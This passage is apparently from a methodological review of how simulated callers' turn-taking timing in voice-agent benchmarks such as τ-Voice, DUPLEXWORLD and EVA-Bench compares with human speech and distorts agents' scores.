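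The share of overlaps also depends on how turns are counted. *HiPLEX* joins stretches of one person's speech that are up to a second apart, so a short pause doesn't end a turn. This tends to count gaps as overlaps, because someone who answers during such a pause appears to be talking over the other person. This may partly explain why more turn changes overlapped in Fisher than in Switchboard, where Levinson and Torreira found about 30%, even though both consist of American telephone calls.

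With those reservations, the available figures compare as follows:

| Behaviour | Simulated users | People | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest ordinary reply after the agent stops | 1 s in *τ-Voice*; 0.5 s plus model time in *Prompts versus Rules* | Median offset between about 0 and 0.67 s | The callers reply too slowly |
| Murmurs per minute of the other party's speech | About 0.3 in *τ-Voice* | About 3 in Switchboard, counting only overlapping ones | This caller probably murmurs too little |
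| Time before giving way when interrupted | 1 s in *τ-Voice* | Median of 3 to 5.5 s in *HiPLEX* | Little, until the definitions match |
| Interruptions | 11 per call in *τ-Voice*; 1.8 to 2.9 with Dialpad's rules | No comparable count | Nothing yet |

The comparison of reply delays is the most reliable because the simulators' delay is a fixed minimum, so it doesn't depend on which 20 calls someone sampled. That minimum, one second, is longer than the median delay in every human collection mentioned so far. People might reply more slowly to a machine, but they would have to slow down a great deal for one second to be their fastest reply.

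The simulated caller murmurs about a tenth as often as people in Switchboard. The Switchboard figure assumes that each person speaks half the time, and it comes from friendly conversation. A customer waiting for a refund may murmur less, and one who knows the agent is a machine may hardly murmur at all. The gap is large enough that the simulated caller probably murmurs too little, but there is no good basis for saying how often it should murmur.

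In the third comparison, people in *HiPLEX* kept talking for several seconds after an interruption, while the simulated caller stops after one second. In Switchboard, however, the median overlap at a turn change was only about a fifth of a second. The two human figures probably describe different events. When a listener tries to take the turn and fails, the speaker may continue for a long time, and overlaps at turn changes don't include that case.

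The rate of overlaps can also match human speech by accident, even when their length differs. The synthetic dialogues in *Enabling Conversational Behavior Reasoning Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech* had 6.7 overlaps a minute, close to the human figure of 6.6. But overlaps took up 4.2% of the synthetic conversations and 6.7% of the human ones, which works out to an average of 0.38 seconds per synthetic overlap and 0.61 per human one.

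### Real callers on the line to a machine

The closest thing to a human reference for interruptions is *When Patients Cut In* (Ellis, Hazel and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 35 calls between a voice agent and real patients who had recently had cataract surgery. The review looked for overlaps while the agent was asking about symptoms, answering questions or summarizing, and found 27 across 20 of the calls.

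Only three of the 27 were attempts to redirect or correct the agent. In 17, the patient mistook an earlier sentence for the end of the agent's turn and began to answer while the agent kept talking. In the other seven, the patient had understood what the agent was going to say and answered early.

These numbers can't be compared directly with the 219 interruptions in Dialpad's sample. Ellis and colleagues looked at selected parts of each call, and their three categories leave out overlaps on the last few words of a turn, which are common in the jigsaw call. Their sample is also small, at 35 calls, and the patients may differ from the customers of a shop or a bank.

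They suggest that real callers mostly overlap with an agent for reasons other than objecting, so the simulated caller's early answers in the jigsaw call may be fairly lifelike.

Ellis and colleagues also built a simulator, and two annotators rated the realism of 74 of its interruptions. Both accepted the same 72 as realistic. But the simulator works in text and cuts off the agent's sentence at a chosen word, so the annotators could judge only whether a patient might plausibly interrupt after that word, not whether the patient would do so 200 ms or a full second later.

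No published study seems to compare a simulated user's timing with that of human callers speaking to the same agent. Research on the realism of simulated users focuses on what they say. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines differences in politeness, how much information users give per turn and how they ask for clarification. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that people used a median of 34 words to convey each part of their request, 40% fewer than any simulator it tested. Extra words also affect spoken tests because they give the agent longer stretches in which to interrupt, but neither paper examines when a caller starts to speak.

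*Agentic-DuplexGen* (2026) already provides a method for such a study. It generates both sides of spoken medical dialogues and compares their offsets with 5,611 from PriMock57, a collection of recorded mock consultations. One of its measures is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the offsets in one set would have to move to match the other. Unlike Jensen-Shannon divergence, it distinguishes small timing differences from large ones. To apply this method to a simulated user, a tester would need people and simulated callers to phone the same agent with the same requests, with each side of the call recorded on its own track.

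*τ-Voice* lists among its limitations that the simulator is "more patient than real users", but gives no human data to support this. The simulated caller's fixed waits may be longer than a real customer's, yet it cuts in quickly once it has heard enough and interrupts 11 times a call. Neither "patient" nor "aggressive" alone describes it. Sierra has said that it wants to validate the caller with human studies.

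### What listeners' ratings measure

People have judged some simulated callers directly, but seldom on their timing. In *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), seven reviewers checked 50 simulated calls to an airline and found that in all of them the caller's words were plausible, the voice sounded human and the caller kept to its goal. Automatic checks later rejected 12% of the calls in a larger set because the simulated user made mistakes, nearly always by departing from its instructions. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) removed 305 of 4,200 calls for similar reasons, such as a caller who skipped a request or hung up while waiting. None of these checks would detect a caller who always replied two seconds late.

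The most surprising ratings are those for SpokenUS, the caller that Lee and colleagues trained to interrupt. Ten listeners gave it an average of 4.06 out of 5, and gave recordings of real people pursuing the same goals 3.67:

| Criterion | SpokenUS | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the voice | 3.92 | 3.58 |
| Conversational flow | 4.14 | 3.64 |
| Authentic spoken behaviour | 4.11 | 3.80 |

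A simulator can't be more human than people are, so the ratings must partly reflect something else. Lee and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. The human recordings have telephone-quality sound, and nearly half of the conversations in that collection come from South Africa, whose accents may have been unfamiliar to the listeners. SpokenUS also expresses emotion and hesitation more consistently than real speakers do, because its training data are labelled for them.

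Three other listeners rated the synthetic speech in the training data against human recordings and reversed the order, giving the synthetic voices 3.88 and the human ones 3.95. That test used different dialogues and a synthesizer that copied the original speakers' voices, so it doesn't contradict the first test, but it does show how much the result depends on the material.

None of the three criteria covers whether the caller spoke at the right moment. Conversational flow comes closest, but its instructions are about whether the caller's responses feel like genuine reactions, whether it behaves like someone seeking help and whether it ends the call properly. The listeners heard the caller's turns and reviewed the rest of the dialogue for context. If they didn't hear the agent's and caller's speech together, they couldn't have noticed a late reply or a badly timed interruption.

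The human recordings contain no barge-ins, so the simulator's interruptions could not be compared with human ones either. In the test of the training data, listeners rated the synthetic barge-ins 3.97, but there is no human score for that item.

Lee and colleagues also selected the dialogues that were rated. They allowed each system up to ten attempts at a goal and used only goals on which every system eventually conveyed all the details. This is sensible for comparing voices, but it leaves out calls in which bad timing led to confusion and the caller never got its request across.

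Listeners could still help judge whether simulated timing sounds human if they heard both sides of a call. A tester could shift the caller's replies in one conversation by a few hundred milliseconds and ask listeners which version sounds more like a real customer. Both versions would have the same words and voice, so any preference would have to come from the timing.

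## How the simulator's timing changes conversations and scores

Unrealistic timing matters because some of its effects change the agent's final score. A caller who starts speaking half a second earlier may miss part of an answer or cause a misunderstanding that takes several turns to clear up.

### Lost words and long silences

Suppose the restaurant's agent says, "The patio is full at seven, but it's free at nine." If the caller interrupts after "seven" and the agent stops, the caller doesn't hear about nine o'clock. The agent has to make the offer again, or the caller settles for something worse, even though the agent had the right answer ready.

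Callers also leave their own sentences unfinished when they stop for the agent. In the jigsaw call from *τ-Voice*, the caller spells out "M, E, I" and has reached the "P" of "Patel" when the agent starts confirming the first name. The caller's settings make it stop one second later. The agent has to ask for the rest of the surname, and the caller resumes spelling 6.4 seconds after it stopped. Most people would probably have finished spelling the surname.

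An interruption can also prevent a later one. If the simulated caller cuts in before the agent reads out an address, the caller can't object to a wrong house number at that point. Dialpad's counts showed at most a weak effect of this kind.

When two people start talking at once, one of them usually carries on. Two programs can instead both stop and wait for each other, leaving the line quiet, or both resume after the same fixed wait and collide again. The caller in *τ-Voice* is unlikely to get stuck this way because it waits five seconds after its own last words, much longer than most agents would. But if the agent waits too, there is a long silence.

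The jigsaw call has a collision of this sort, which starts with a side remark:

1. At 82.4 seconds, while the agent is asking the caller to confirm the exchange, the caller says "Give me a moment." The simulator inserts such phrases to imitate a distracted caller talking to someone else.
2. At 84.4 seconds, the agent starts to say "Sure, take your time" and the caller starts to answer the earlier question with "Yes, the one wi".
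3. The caller stops after one second, and the agent finishes its sentence at about 86.2 seconds.
4. Nobody speaks until 90.0 seconds, when the agent asks for an item ID. The caller's settings wouldn't have let it speak until about 90.6 seconds.

The log labels the collision as two interruptions, one by the caller and one by the agent. Both started in the same 200 ms tick, so the log can't show who spoke first. The agent also gets an error for responding to the side remark, although "Sure, take your time" is a reasonable reply to a customer who says "Give me a moment".

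### An early answer and five seconds of silence

Earlier in the same call, the caller answers a question slightly early and gets no reply:

| Simulated time | Agent | Caller |
|---|---|---|
| 61.0–67.8 s | Says it has found the account, then asks "Which would you like to do fir" | Silent |
| 67.8–69.2 s | Finishes the word "first?" | "Jigsaw first." |
| 69.2–74.4 s | Silent | Silent |
| 74.4–77.0 s | Silent | "Can you switch it to the easiest puzzle?" |
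| 77.0–78.8 s | Silent | Silent |
| From 78.8 s | Asks the caller to confirm the exchange | Listening |

*τ-Voice* counts an interruption by the caller, a successful yield by the agent and then a no-response error. An agent yields successfully if it stops within two seconds of an interruption. That was easy here because the caller answered over the last syllable of the agent's question, and the agent may have simply finished asking it. If the caller had waited another 300 ms, there would have been no interruption to count, but the agent might still have stayed silent.

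The overlap is only one possible cause of the silence. The agent's service may have mishandled a reply that began before its own speech had ended. But the simulator also dropped 150 ms of audio, to imitate a bad connection, in the same tick that the caller began to speak. The reply was also short, because the caller is instructed to use one or two words where possible, and a short reply gives the agent less to detect.

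The agent also failed to respond later in the call when there was no overlap, so overlap isn't necessary for this failure. At 128.2 seconds, the caller answered the offer of an exchange with "Yes, please", in a voice the simulator had muffled, and heard nothing for 5.2 seconds. The agent was Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash, which responded to 96% of the caller's turns in retail calls with clean audio and 79% in realistic ones. The realistic calls combine noise, accents and interruptions, so this difference doesn't isolate timing either. A tester could learn more about the effect of timing by running the call up to "Jigsaw first" many times and delaying those words by 400 ms in half of the runs.

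The caller's patience also affects what counts as a missing reply. *τ-Voice* defines a no-response error without a time limit, so the deadline seems to be the moment when the caller speaks again. An agent that needed 5.5 seconds to reply would fail with this caller and pass with a more patient one.

The silence after "Yes, please" did more harm than the one after "Jigsaw first". The caller had just agreed to the exchange, but when it spoke again it said, "Now, can we check my address?", even though its instructions for a silent agent are to check in without volunteering anything new. The agent never returned to the puzzle, and the missing exchange was one reason the call failed. The agent also left the wrong address on both orders, so the call would have failed anyway. In a simpler task, the caller's change of subject could have decided the result.

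The instructions also tell the caller to hang up in frustration if the agent ignores two check-ins. With five-second waits, the caller can hang up after about 15 seconds of silence. Tools respond instantly in this simulation, so an agent that works properly has little reason to be silent for that long. But if an agent used a slow booking system, the caller could hang up before the search finished.

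### The same tasks with and without interruptions

One call can show how timing might affect a score, but not how often it does. *τ-Voice* tested this on its 114 retail tasks by starting with clean calls, in which the caller never interrupts or murmurs, and adding one kind of difficulty at a time. The table gives the share of tasks that each company's agent completed, with the change from clean calls in percentage points:

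| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Turn-taking behaviour added | 33% (−11) | 57% (−14) | 52% (+4) | 47% (−7) |
| Noise added | 40% (−4) | 67% (−4) | 46% (−2) | 51% (−4) |
| Accents added | 44% (−1) | 60% (−11) | 30% (−18) | 44% (−10) |
| Everything added | 30% (−15) | 45% (−26) | 39% (−10) | 38% (−17) |

Turn-taking behaviour hurt Google's and OpenAI's agents more than noise or accents did, while xAI's agent scored slightly higher with it, by only about four or five tasks. If the tasks were independent samples, the standard error of the difference between two scores would be about six percentage points. Chance could easily explain xAI's gain, but OpenAI's loss is more than twice the standard error. Comparing results task by task would be more precise. The paper reports such tests for the full realistic condition but puts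 those for turn-taking alone in its supplementary material.

The turn-taking condition added murmurs, coughs, sneezes and side remarks like "Give me a moment" as well as interruptions. In the realistic calls, coughs, sneezes and side remarks come at a combined rate of 0.7 per minute, or about two in a three-minute call, far fewer than the 11 interruptions per call in Dialpad's sample. But if a cough makes the agent stop, it can cut off an answer just as a real interruption would. In realistic retail calls, OpenAI's agent correctly ignored only 6% of the coughs and sneezes, 8% of the side remarks and 3% of the murmurs. Some of the 14-point loss could therefore come from sounds unrelated to when the caller takes a turn.

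To isolate the effect of interruptions, a tester could remove the coughs and side remarks and have the caller say the same words either during the agent's speech or after it. *EchoChain* made a similar comparison, and failures fell by 40% when the same words came after the agent's reply instead of during it.

The agents in the table date from December 2025 to February 2026, and newer ones complete many more tasks. According to Sierra's web page on *τ-Voice*, the best overall result rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, when xAI's grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 beat the previous best by 29 points. Sierra attributes the jump to explicit reasoning in the voice model, and says the best text agents score about 85% on the same tasks. GPT-Live-1 scores 74.5% on the later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis.

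It is unclear whether newer agents are as sensitive to the caller's timing. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the main model in OpenAI's earlier voice systems couldn't start work until a small detector signaled that the user's turn was over. GPT-Live doesn't have to wait for that signal. It can also hand reasoning to other models, so the reasoning may continue when an interruption stops its speech. Both changes could reduce the 14-point loss, but confirming this would require repeating the turn-taking test with GPT-Live.

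### A fast examiner and a slow one

In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*, Lin and colleagues compared their fast Examiner, which may interrupt, with the slow one, which waits, without adding coughs or noise. A language model then scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on how well the agent handled corrections, kept track of the things under discussion (entity tracking) and dealt with unsafe requests:

| Agent | Pace | Correction | Entity tracking | Safety |
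|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze-Omni | Fast | 2.74 | 2.62 | 3.94 |
| Freeze-Omni | Slow | 3.50 | 2.86 | 4.27 |
| Moshi | Fast | 2.88 | 2.76 | 3.67 |
| Moshi | Slow | 3.46 | 3.84 | 3.51 |
| GPT-Realtime | Fast | 4.02 | 4.51 | 4.44 |
| GPT-Realtime | Slow | 3.94 | 4.12 | 4.53 |

The slow pace helped Freeze-Omni and Moshi with corrections and entity tracking. The largest gain was Moshi's 1.08 points on entity tracking, which widened its lead over Freeze-Omni from 0.14 to almost one point. GPT-Realtime did worse on both tasks at the slow pace, though its 0.08-point drop on corrections is probably noise. On safety, Freeze-Omni and GPT-Realtime scored higher at the slow pace and Moshi scored lower.

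Lin and colleagues conclude that a slower partner gives a model more time to work out what the user is referring to, and that it also improves safety. Their table only partly supports this, since Moshi's safety score and GPT-Realtime's entity-tracking score both fell at the slow pace. They also report that the slow pace raised GPT-Realtime's instruction-following scores in the entity-tracking conversations by roughly half a point to a point. Those scores cover single moments in a conversation, while the table's scores cover the whole conversation. The two can therefore move in opposite directions, but when they do, it is hard to say that the slow pace simply helped.

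Another possible explanation is that the fast Examiner interrupts the agent before it can show that it understood a correction. Suppose the diner says, "Actually, make it Saturday," and the agent begins, "Of course, I'll change that to". If the Examiner interrupts there with its next request, the agent never says "Saturday". The scoring model checks the transcript for an acknowledgement of the correction, so it may mark the agent down even if the agent understood. At the slow pace, the agent would finish its sentence and get the credit.

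The charts of scores over time are also hard to compare across paces. Lin and colleagues average the scores in 15-second intervals and find that GPT-Realtime and Moshi often recover from an early drop in following instructions when the pace is slow, but rarely when it is fast. After 45 seconds, though, a fast Examiner may be on its third request while a slow one is still on its second. The third request may depend on more of the earlier conversation, so the two conversations may not be equally difficult at that point.

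The scores are also imprecise. On 120 conversations, the scoring model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.59 to 0.69. That is high enough to take Moshi's gain in entity tracking seriously, but not score differences of 0.1. The Examiner is also GPT-Realtime, so when GPT-Realtime is the model being tested, it may cope well with a fast partner partly because the partner pauses and yields the way it does.

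### Hesitations are a different problem

More lifelike speech can also lower an agent's score for reasons other than the timing of turns. Lee and colleagues compared how well agents recorded the details of a booking when the caller was SpokenUS and when it was Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. They measured slot F1, which is high only if the agent records most of the required details and most of what it records is correct. They used 84 conversations in which the caller had conveyed every detail, so any missing detail was one the agent had failed to record.

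The agent received the caller's words as text, through a speech recognizer or, where it could process sound, as audio:

| Agent | Caller | Text | Speech recognizer | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 86.8 | 83.1 | n/a |
| GPT-4.1-mini | SpokenUS | 73.8 | 49.5 | n/a |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | SpokenUS | 62.0 | 48.3 | 56.1 |

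With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, the speech recognizer lowered the score by 24.3 points when SpokenUS was the caller, but by only 3.7 with the other caller. Two other agents lost 16.3 and 20.1 points with SpokenUS. The drops with SpokenUS are large, but they come from comparing two ways of delivering the caller's words, so they don't measure the effect of timing.

Hesitations are a more likely cause. The recognizer got 18.78% of words wrong in turns with hesitations, repetitions or self-corrections and 10.68% in fluent turns. Some of these errors were harmless, such as a missing "uh", but others affected names, days and numbers of people. Over all turns, the recognizer made fewer errors with SpokenUS than with the other caller (11.36% against 15.09%), so which words it got wrong matters more than how many. In the training data for SpokenUS, Lee and colleagues placed hesitations mainly around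 the details of the booking, because people hesitate more there. A caller that says "a table for, uh, th- three" therefore stumbles on the words that count towards the score. The agents made this worse by accepting doubtful details without asking the caller to confirm them.

Even when GPT-4.1-mini received perfect text, it scored 13 points lower with SpokenUS. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the way SpokenUS spreads its request over the conversation. SpokenUS had mentioned 49% of the details by its third turn, while Qwen2.5-Omni-3B had mentioned 70%. This pacing occurs over turns rather than fractions of a second. It isn't equally hard for every agent, since Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored almost the same with both callers when it received text.

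None of these results shows what happens when SpokenUS interrupts. Lee and colleagues didn't run the test with its interruptions switched off, and SpokenUS can't interrupt if it receives the agent's reply as one finished recording. To measure the effect of timing, they would need to keep the caller's words and hesitations the same and change only when the caller speaks.

### Settings that matter as much as the agent

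Bhosale and colleagues tested how far the scores in *DUPLEXWORLD* depend on the test program itself. They kept the agent, GPT-Realtime-2.1, the same and changed only the language model that writes the caller's words. Each version had 45 conversations:

| Caller's language model | Tasks completed | Agent's turn-taking score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12 (27%) | 0.661 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 17 (38%) | 0.626 |
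| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26 (58%) | 0.716 |

The best and worst results differ by 31 percentage points. Across the whole benchmark, four of the five agents completed between 19% and 49% of tasks, a spread of 30 points, so changing the source of the caller's lines mattered about as much as changing the agent. With only 45 conversations per version, the middle result could plausibly match either of the others, but the gap between the highest and lowest is too large to attribute to chance.

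The agent's turn-taking score also changed by up to 0.09, even though a separate model controls when the caller interrupts or murmurs. The score can therefore improve without any improvement in the agent's timing if the conversation is easier, for example because the agent has less to look up.

The agent also has to detect the caller's voice, using a voice activity detector with a threshold for how strong a sound must be to count as speech. Bhosale and colleagues found that at the default threshold of 0.5, the agent could barely hear some synthetic voices. One voice got no response in any of 27 sessions. In 67 of 128 simulations, the agent greeted the caller and then fell silent. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 largely solved the problem. A tester who hadn't checked the threshold would probably have concluded that the agent was bad at taking its turn. A quiet or muffled voice could also explain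 some missing replies in other benchmarks, including the one after "Yes, please" in the jigsaw call.

The time limit also affects scores. A conversation in *DUPLEXWORLD* scores zero if it reaches 20 minutes of simulated time. When Bhosale and colleagues left such conversations out, one agent's completion rate rose from 38.3% to 46.9% and another's from 10.8% to 21.3%, which reduced the ratio between them from 3.5 to 2.2. But agents that are lost or stuck are more likely to run out of time, so leaving these conversations out removes some genuine failures along with those that a slow caller may have caused.

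*DUPLEXWORLD* also has a limit of 20 minutes of real time, which ended 302 of its 3,375 customer-service conversations, about 9%. All of these conversations also scored zero. The simulated clock stops while the caller's language model works, but real time keeps passing. A slow caller model could therefore lower the agent's score without causing any audible delay. This may have contributed to the differences between the three callers, but the paper doesn't break down the timeouts by caller.

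### How an inactive agent can score well

An agent can also get a good turn-taking score by doing very little, as long as the caller is patient. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic completed 1.1% of the tasks in *DUPLEXWORLD*, and in more than half of its customer-service conversations it never used a tool. Yet its turn-taking score was 0.566, compared with 0.388 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which completed 39.8% of the tasks.

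The turn-taking score averages how punctual each change of speaker was, but it falls to zero for the whole conversation if the agent leaves even one of the caller's turns unanswered. A silent agent therefore scores zero, but one that replies promptly and never looks anything up can do well, because no searches delay it. Bhosale and colleagues think Gemini scored so poorly because it often paused to use its tools.

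Staying silent helps an agent's score even more on their measure of selectivity, the share of coughs and side remarks that the agent correctly ignores. An agent that seldom reacts to anything ignores nearly all of them, and Nova 2 Sonic scored between 0.960 and 0.995 in every setting.

In the customer-service calls, the simulated caller asks for something and waits, so an inactive agent can still answer every turn. In the navigation tasks, the simulated pedestrian keeps walking and reporting what they see, so an agent that says little soon leaves a turn unanswered. Nova 2 Sonic's turn-taking score fell to 0.062 in these tasks, though Amazon's service also cut many of the sessions short. Bhosale and colleagues argue that the agent had hardly changed its behaviour, and that its score fell because the new situation penalised inactivity.

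They recommend reporting, alongside every completion score, how often an agent does less work than the task requires. In the customer-service settings, this share had a rank correlation of −0.85 with task completion, compared with −0.06 for the turn-taking score. A tester could also make the simulated customer less patient, for example by having it ask "Have you found it yet?" during a long wait. This would expose an agent that had stopped working, but it would also interrupt one that was still searching.

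## Comparing models that each had a different conversation

An agent's behaviour affects how hard its test is. A reactive caller speaks in response to what the agent does, so an agent that gives short answers may face far fewer interruptions than one that gives long answers. Two agents that handle interruptions equally well can therefore get different scores from the same caller with the same settings.

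### One setting, two tests

With β at 0.3, the rule-based caller from *Prompts versus Rules* can interrupt only after 7.45 seconds of agent speech. Suppose that two restaurant agents each have 24 seconds of information to give. The brief agent gives it in six turns of four seconds, so the caller never interrupts it. If the wordy agent takes two turns of 12 seconds, the caller can interrupt both, at any suitable pause in the last four and a half seconds of each.

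Suppose also that either agent would complete 90% of bookings if nobody interrupted, but that the brief agent loses the booking whenever someone does:

| | Brief agent | Wordy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per call | 0 | 2 |
| Interruptions that ruin the booking | All | 1 in 10 |
| Bookings completed | 90% | 73% |

The agent that can't handle interruptions scores 17 points higher. Raising β to 1.0 would hardly change this, because the caller would still wait for 12 words, and the brief agent's turns are barely that long.

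Whether this comparison is fair depends on what the tester wants to know. A restaurant choosing an agent may care only about completed bookings, and short turns are a good way to avoid interruptions. In that case, the 17 points belong in the score, provided that real customers interrupt as the simulated one does. But a developer who wants to know which agent recovers better from interruptions can't tell from this comparison how well the agent with short turns recovers.

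The tester can't fix this afterwards by comparing only calls with the same number of interruptions. The brief agent's interrupted calls would be the unusual ones in which it gave a long explanation, perhaps because the booking had already gone wrong.

Dialpad suggests that future simulated callers could adapt their patience to the agent's rhythm. A caller that waited for 60% of the agent's usual turn would interrupt the wordy agent after 7.2 seconds and the brief one after 2.4. Both agents would face interruptions, but the brief agent's caller would wait only a third as long, and few real customers become that much less patient because an agent is brief.

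### Giving every model the same history

In *MTR-DuplexBench*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) object to the live Examiner in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* because it "does not guarantee consistent interaction data for the same task". They want every model to get the same input in every round.

Simply replaying the user's side of a recorded conversation doesn't achieve this over several rounds, because the user's later lines may not fit what the model has said. Zhang and colleagues call this context inconsistency, and they avoid it by replacing the model's earlier answers with the original partner's speech. The model answers only the current turn. The benchmark mutes the user's next turn, and the model can speak from the start of the current turn until the end of the muted one.

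Suppose that in a recorded booking, the receptionist says the patio is full and the caller asks about Friday. A model in the receptionist's place might have offered an indoor table instead. When the model has to answer the question about Friday, its history still contains the recorded receptionist's reply, so the question makes sense, and every other model receives it after the same words.

The benchmark applies this method to 200 two-minute human conversations from CANDOR, with an average of 5.88 rounds each. To find the rounds, Zhang and colleagues run GPT-4o six times, group the turns that overlap by at least 30%, and take the median start and end of each group. They do this because people's turns overlap and GPT-4o divides the same conversation differently on different attempts.

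The drawback of this method is that a model's mistakes don't affect later rounds. If it books Thursday in the second round, the receptionist's "Friday" replaces that answer by the third. If it talks for too long, nobody reacts, because the user's next turn is silent. The method is good for comparing individual answers, but it can't show whether a small misunderstanding early in a call ruins the booking later. A live partner can show that, which is the main reason to accept its inconsistency.

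### What the usual remedies repair

One way to make tests with a live simulated user more alike is to fix the random seed, as *τ-Voice* does. Background noises then occur at the same simulated times for every agent, but not at the same point in the conversation. A dog barking at 40 seconds might cover the caller's surname in one call and fall in a silence in another.

Dialpad instead seeds its caller's hesitations from the text of each line, so a sentence gets the same "um" in the same place whenever the caller says it. If the caller words the sentence differently, the hesitations change. Bhosale and colleagues assign one voice to each scenario, so no agent gets an easier set of voices than another.

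Lin and colleagues say that their Examiner's synthetic speech gives every model identical acoustic conditions. At best, only the voice is identical, because the Examiner generates its words during each conversation and their timing differs from model to model.

With fixed cues and adaptive timing, as in *DuplexAct*, the simulated user also says the same words to every model. But the cues can arrive at different points in each conversation, and a model that has already stopped talking when a cue arrives isn't interrupted.

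Repeating each test reduces the effect of chance. Bogavelli and colleagues ran each of their 213 scenarios five times per agent. For the agents they analysed more closely, differences between runs of the same scenario accounted for 40 to 80% of the variance in scores given by judge models and 53 to 100% of the variance in scores calculated by fixed formulas. A single run is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle a particular scenario.

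This variation across five runs can come from the caller as well as the agent, although Bogavelli and colleagues attribute it to the agent's randomness. Their caller is also driven by a language model, so its wording and timing can change between runs. A tester could isolate the agent's share by replaying the same opening of a call many times and comparing only the agent's next reply.

Bhosale and colleagues also used five runs per scenario. Their best agent completed 49% of tasks on average, but it succeeded in all five runs in only about 15% of scenarios. They also estimate the chance of three successes in a row. If an agent passes *c* of its five runs, the estimate for that scenario is

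C(*c*, 3) / C(5, 3)

where C(*n*, 3) is the number of ways to choose three runs from *n*. Four passes give 4/10, or 40%. GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 43% of tasks on average. If each attempt at every task had the same 43% chance, it would have passed three in a row about 8% of the time, but the estimate is 21%. Its failures were therefore concentrated in particular scenarios, where a developer can look for the cause.

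Repeated runs would not fix the comparison between the two restaurant agents. The caller would still not interrupt the brief agent, even in a hundred runs, so the extra runs would only make the 17-point lead look more reliable.

Pairing compares agents task by task, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the comparison. Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks, and one completes 60 and the other 50. If the better agent completed 12 tasks that the other failed, and the other completed two that the better agent failed, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. If those numbers were 30 and 20, the probability would be about 20%, although the total scores are the same. *τ-Voice* pairs its results by task and finds statistically significant drops from clean to realistic retail calls for all three agents. However, the two conversations in a pair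 share only the task, so one agent may have faced nine interruptions and the other none.

The easiest remedy is to report how often the caller actually interrupted. *Prompts versus Rules* asks developers to publish these rates relative to the caller's opportunities to interrupt. To compare agents, a tester needs a separate rate for each one, along with the number of calls that had no interruption. A reader who saw an interruption rate of zero beside the brief agent's 90% score would know that the score doesn't measure how the agent handles interruptions, but not what it would have scored if the caller had interrupted. Planned interventions, such as those in *Joi-Bench-Task*, come closest to showing that, because nearly every agent gets nearly every one.

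### Who made the first mistake

A simulated user's own mistakes can also make an agent fail. To find out how often this happened, *τ-Voice* reviewed 91 failed calls from two groups of tasks. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 could complete the "voice-fragile" tasks in text, but most of the voice agents failed them even with clean audio. Most of the voice agents completed the "noise-fragile" tasks with clean audio but failed them in realistic calls, which had noise, accents and interruptions.

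Two people examined each call and labelled its first critical error:

| Who made the error | Kind of error | Voice-fragile | Noise-fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Faulty logic | 13 | 16 |
| Agent | Misheard the caller | 10 | 16 |
| Agent | Made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Agent | Didn't respond | 1 | 4 |
| Agent | Ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated user | Faulty logic | 9 | 1 |
| Simulated user | Ended the call early | 0 | 4 |

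The agent made the first critical error in 79% of the voice-fragile calls and 90% of the noise-fragile ones. The two raters agreed on 84% of the calls and settled the rest by discussion. The paper doesn't specify whether they had to agree on who made the error, what kind it was, or both. If they only had to agree on who made it, the 84% is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because two people who randomly blamed the agent 85% of the time would agree on 74% of the calls.

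Sierra concludes that the failures mostly reflect the agents' behaviour. That is reasonable for obvious caller mistakes, such as asking for the wrong thing, but the review could easily miss failures caused by the caller's timing. If the restaurant caller interrupts before hearing that the patio is free at nine, and the agent never repeats the offer and books a table inside, a rater would probably label this as the agent's faulty logic. The rater wouldn't count the interruption, because interrupting isn't an error in itself.

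Mishearing raises the same problem. The agents often got names and email addresses wrong, even when the caller spelled them out. The simulated caller can stop partway through a name when an agent talks over the caller, as happened with "Patel" in the jigsaw call. If the agent then searched for the customer using half a surname, the error would be the agent's, but a caller who finished spelling might have prevented it. Mishearing accounts for 26 of the 91 failures, and the labels don't indicate how many of those began with the caller stopping early.

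The review also covered only failures, so it misses calls that an agent passed because the caller's timing happened to be easy, as it would be for the brief restaurant agent.

A tester could check for such effects by rerunning a failed call several times from just before the first critical error, shifting the caller's words by half a second in some of the runs. If the agent succeeded more often in those runs, the timing had contributed to the failure, whoever made the first mistake.

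### Rejecting bad calls before scoring

*EVA-Bench* checks its simulated user in every call, including the successful ones, and repeats any call that fails a check before scoring the agent. There are three checks:

- *The ending.* The call must end because the caller hung up or because the agent failed to respond. This mainly catches broken connections.
- *The caller's behaviour.* A language model looks for five faults: ending the call too early, breaking the rules for the caller's choices, leaving out information, asking for extra changes, and repeating a request that the agent has already carried out.
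- *The caller's speech.* A model that can process audio checks that the caller pronounced names, codes and other important details correctly.

Across four agents, 12.0% of calls needed repeating, nearly always because of the caller's behaviour. Among 714 calls with behavioural faults, the caller ended the call too early in 64%, broke its decision rules in 53% and left out information in 29%. Many calls had more than one fault.

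None of the checks covers timing, so a caller that talked over every sentence would still pass if it eventually conveyed the right details. Bad timing might sometimes cause a fault that the checks do catch, such as when the caller talks over a question and never answers it. But the agent falling silent counts as a valid ending, so if it fell silent because the caller spoke at an awkward moment, the call would pass the check and count against the agent. Bogavelli and colleagues therefore go too far when they call task failures "unambiguously attributable to agent error".

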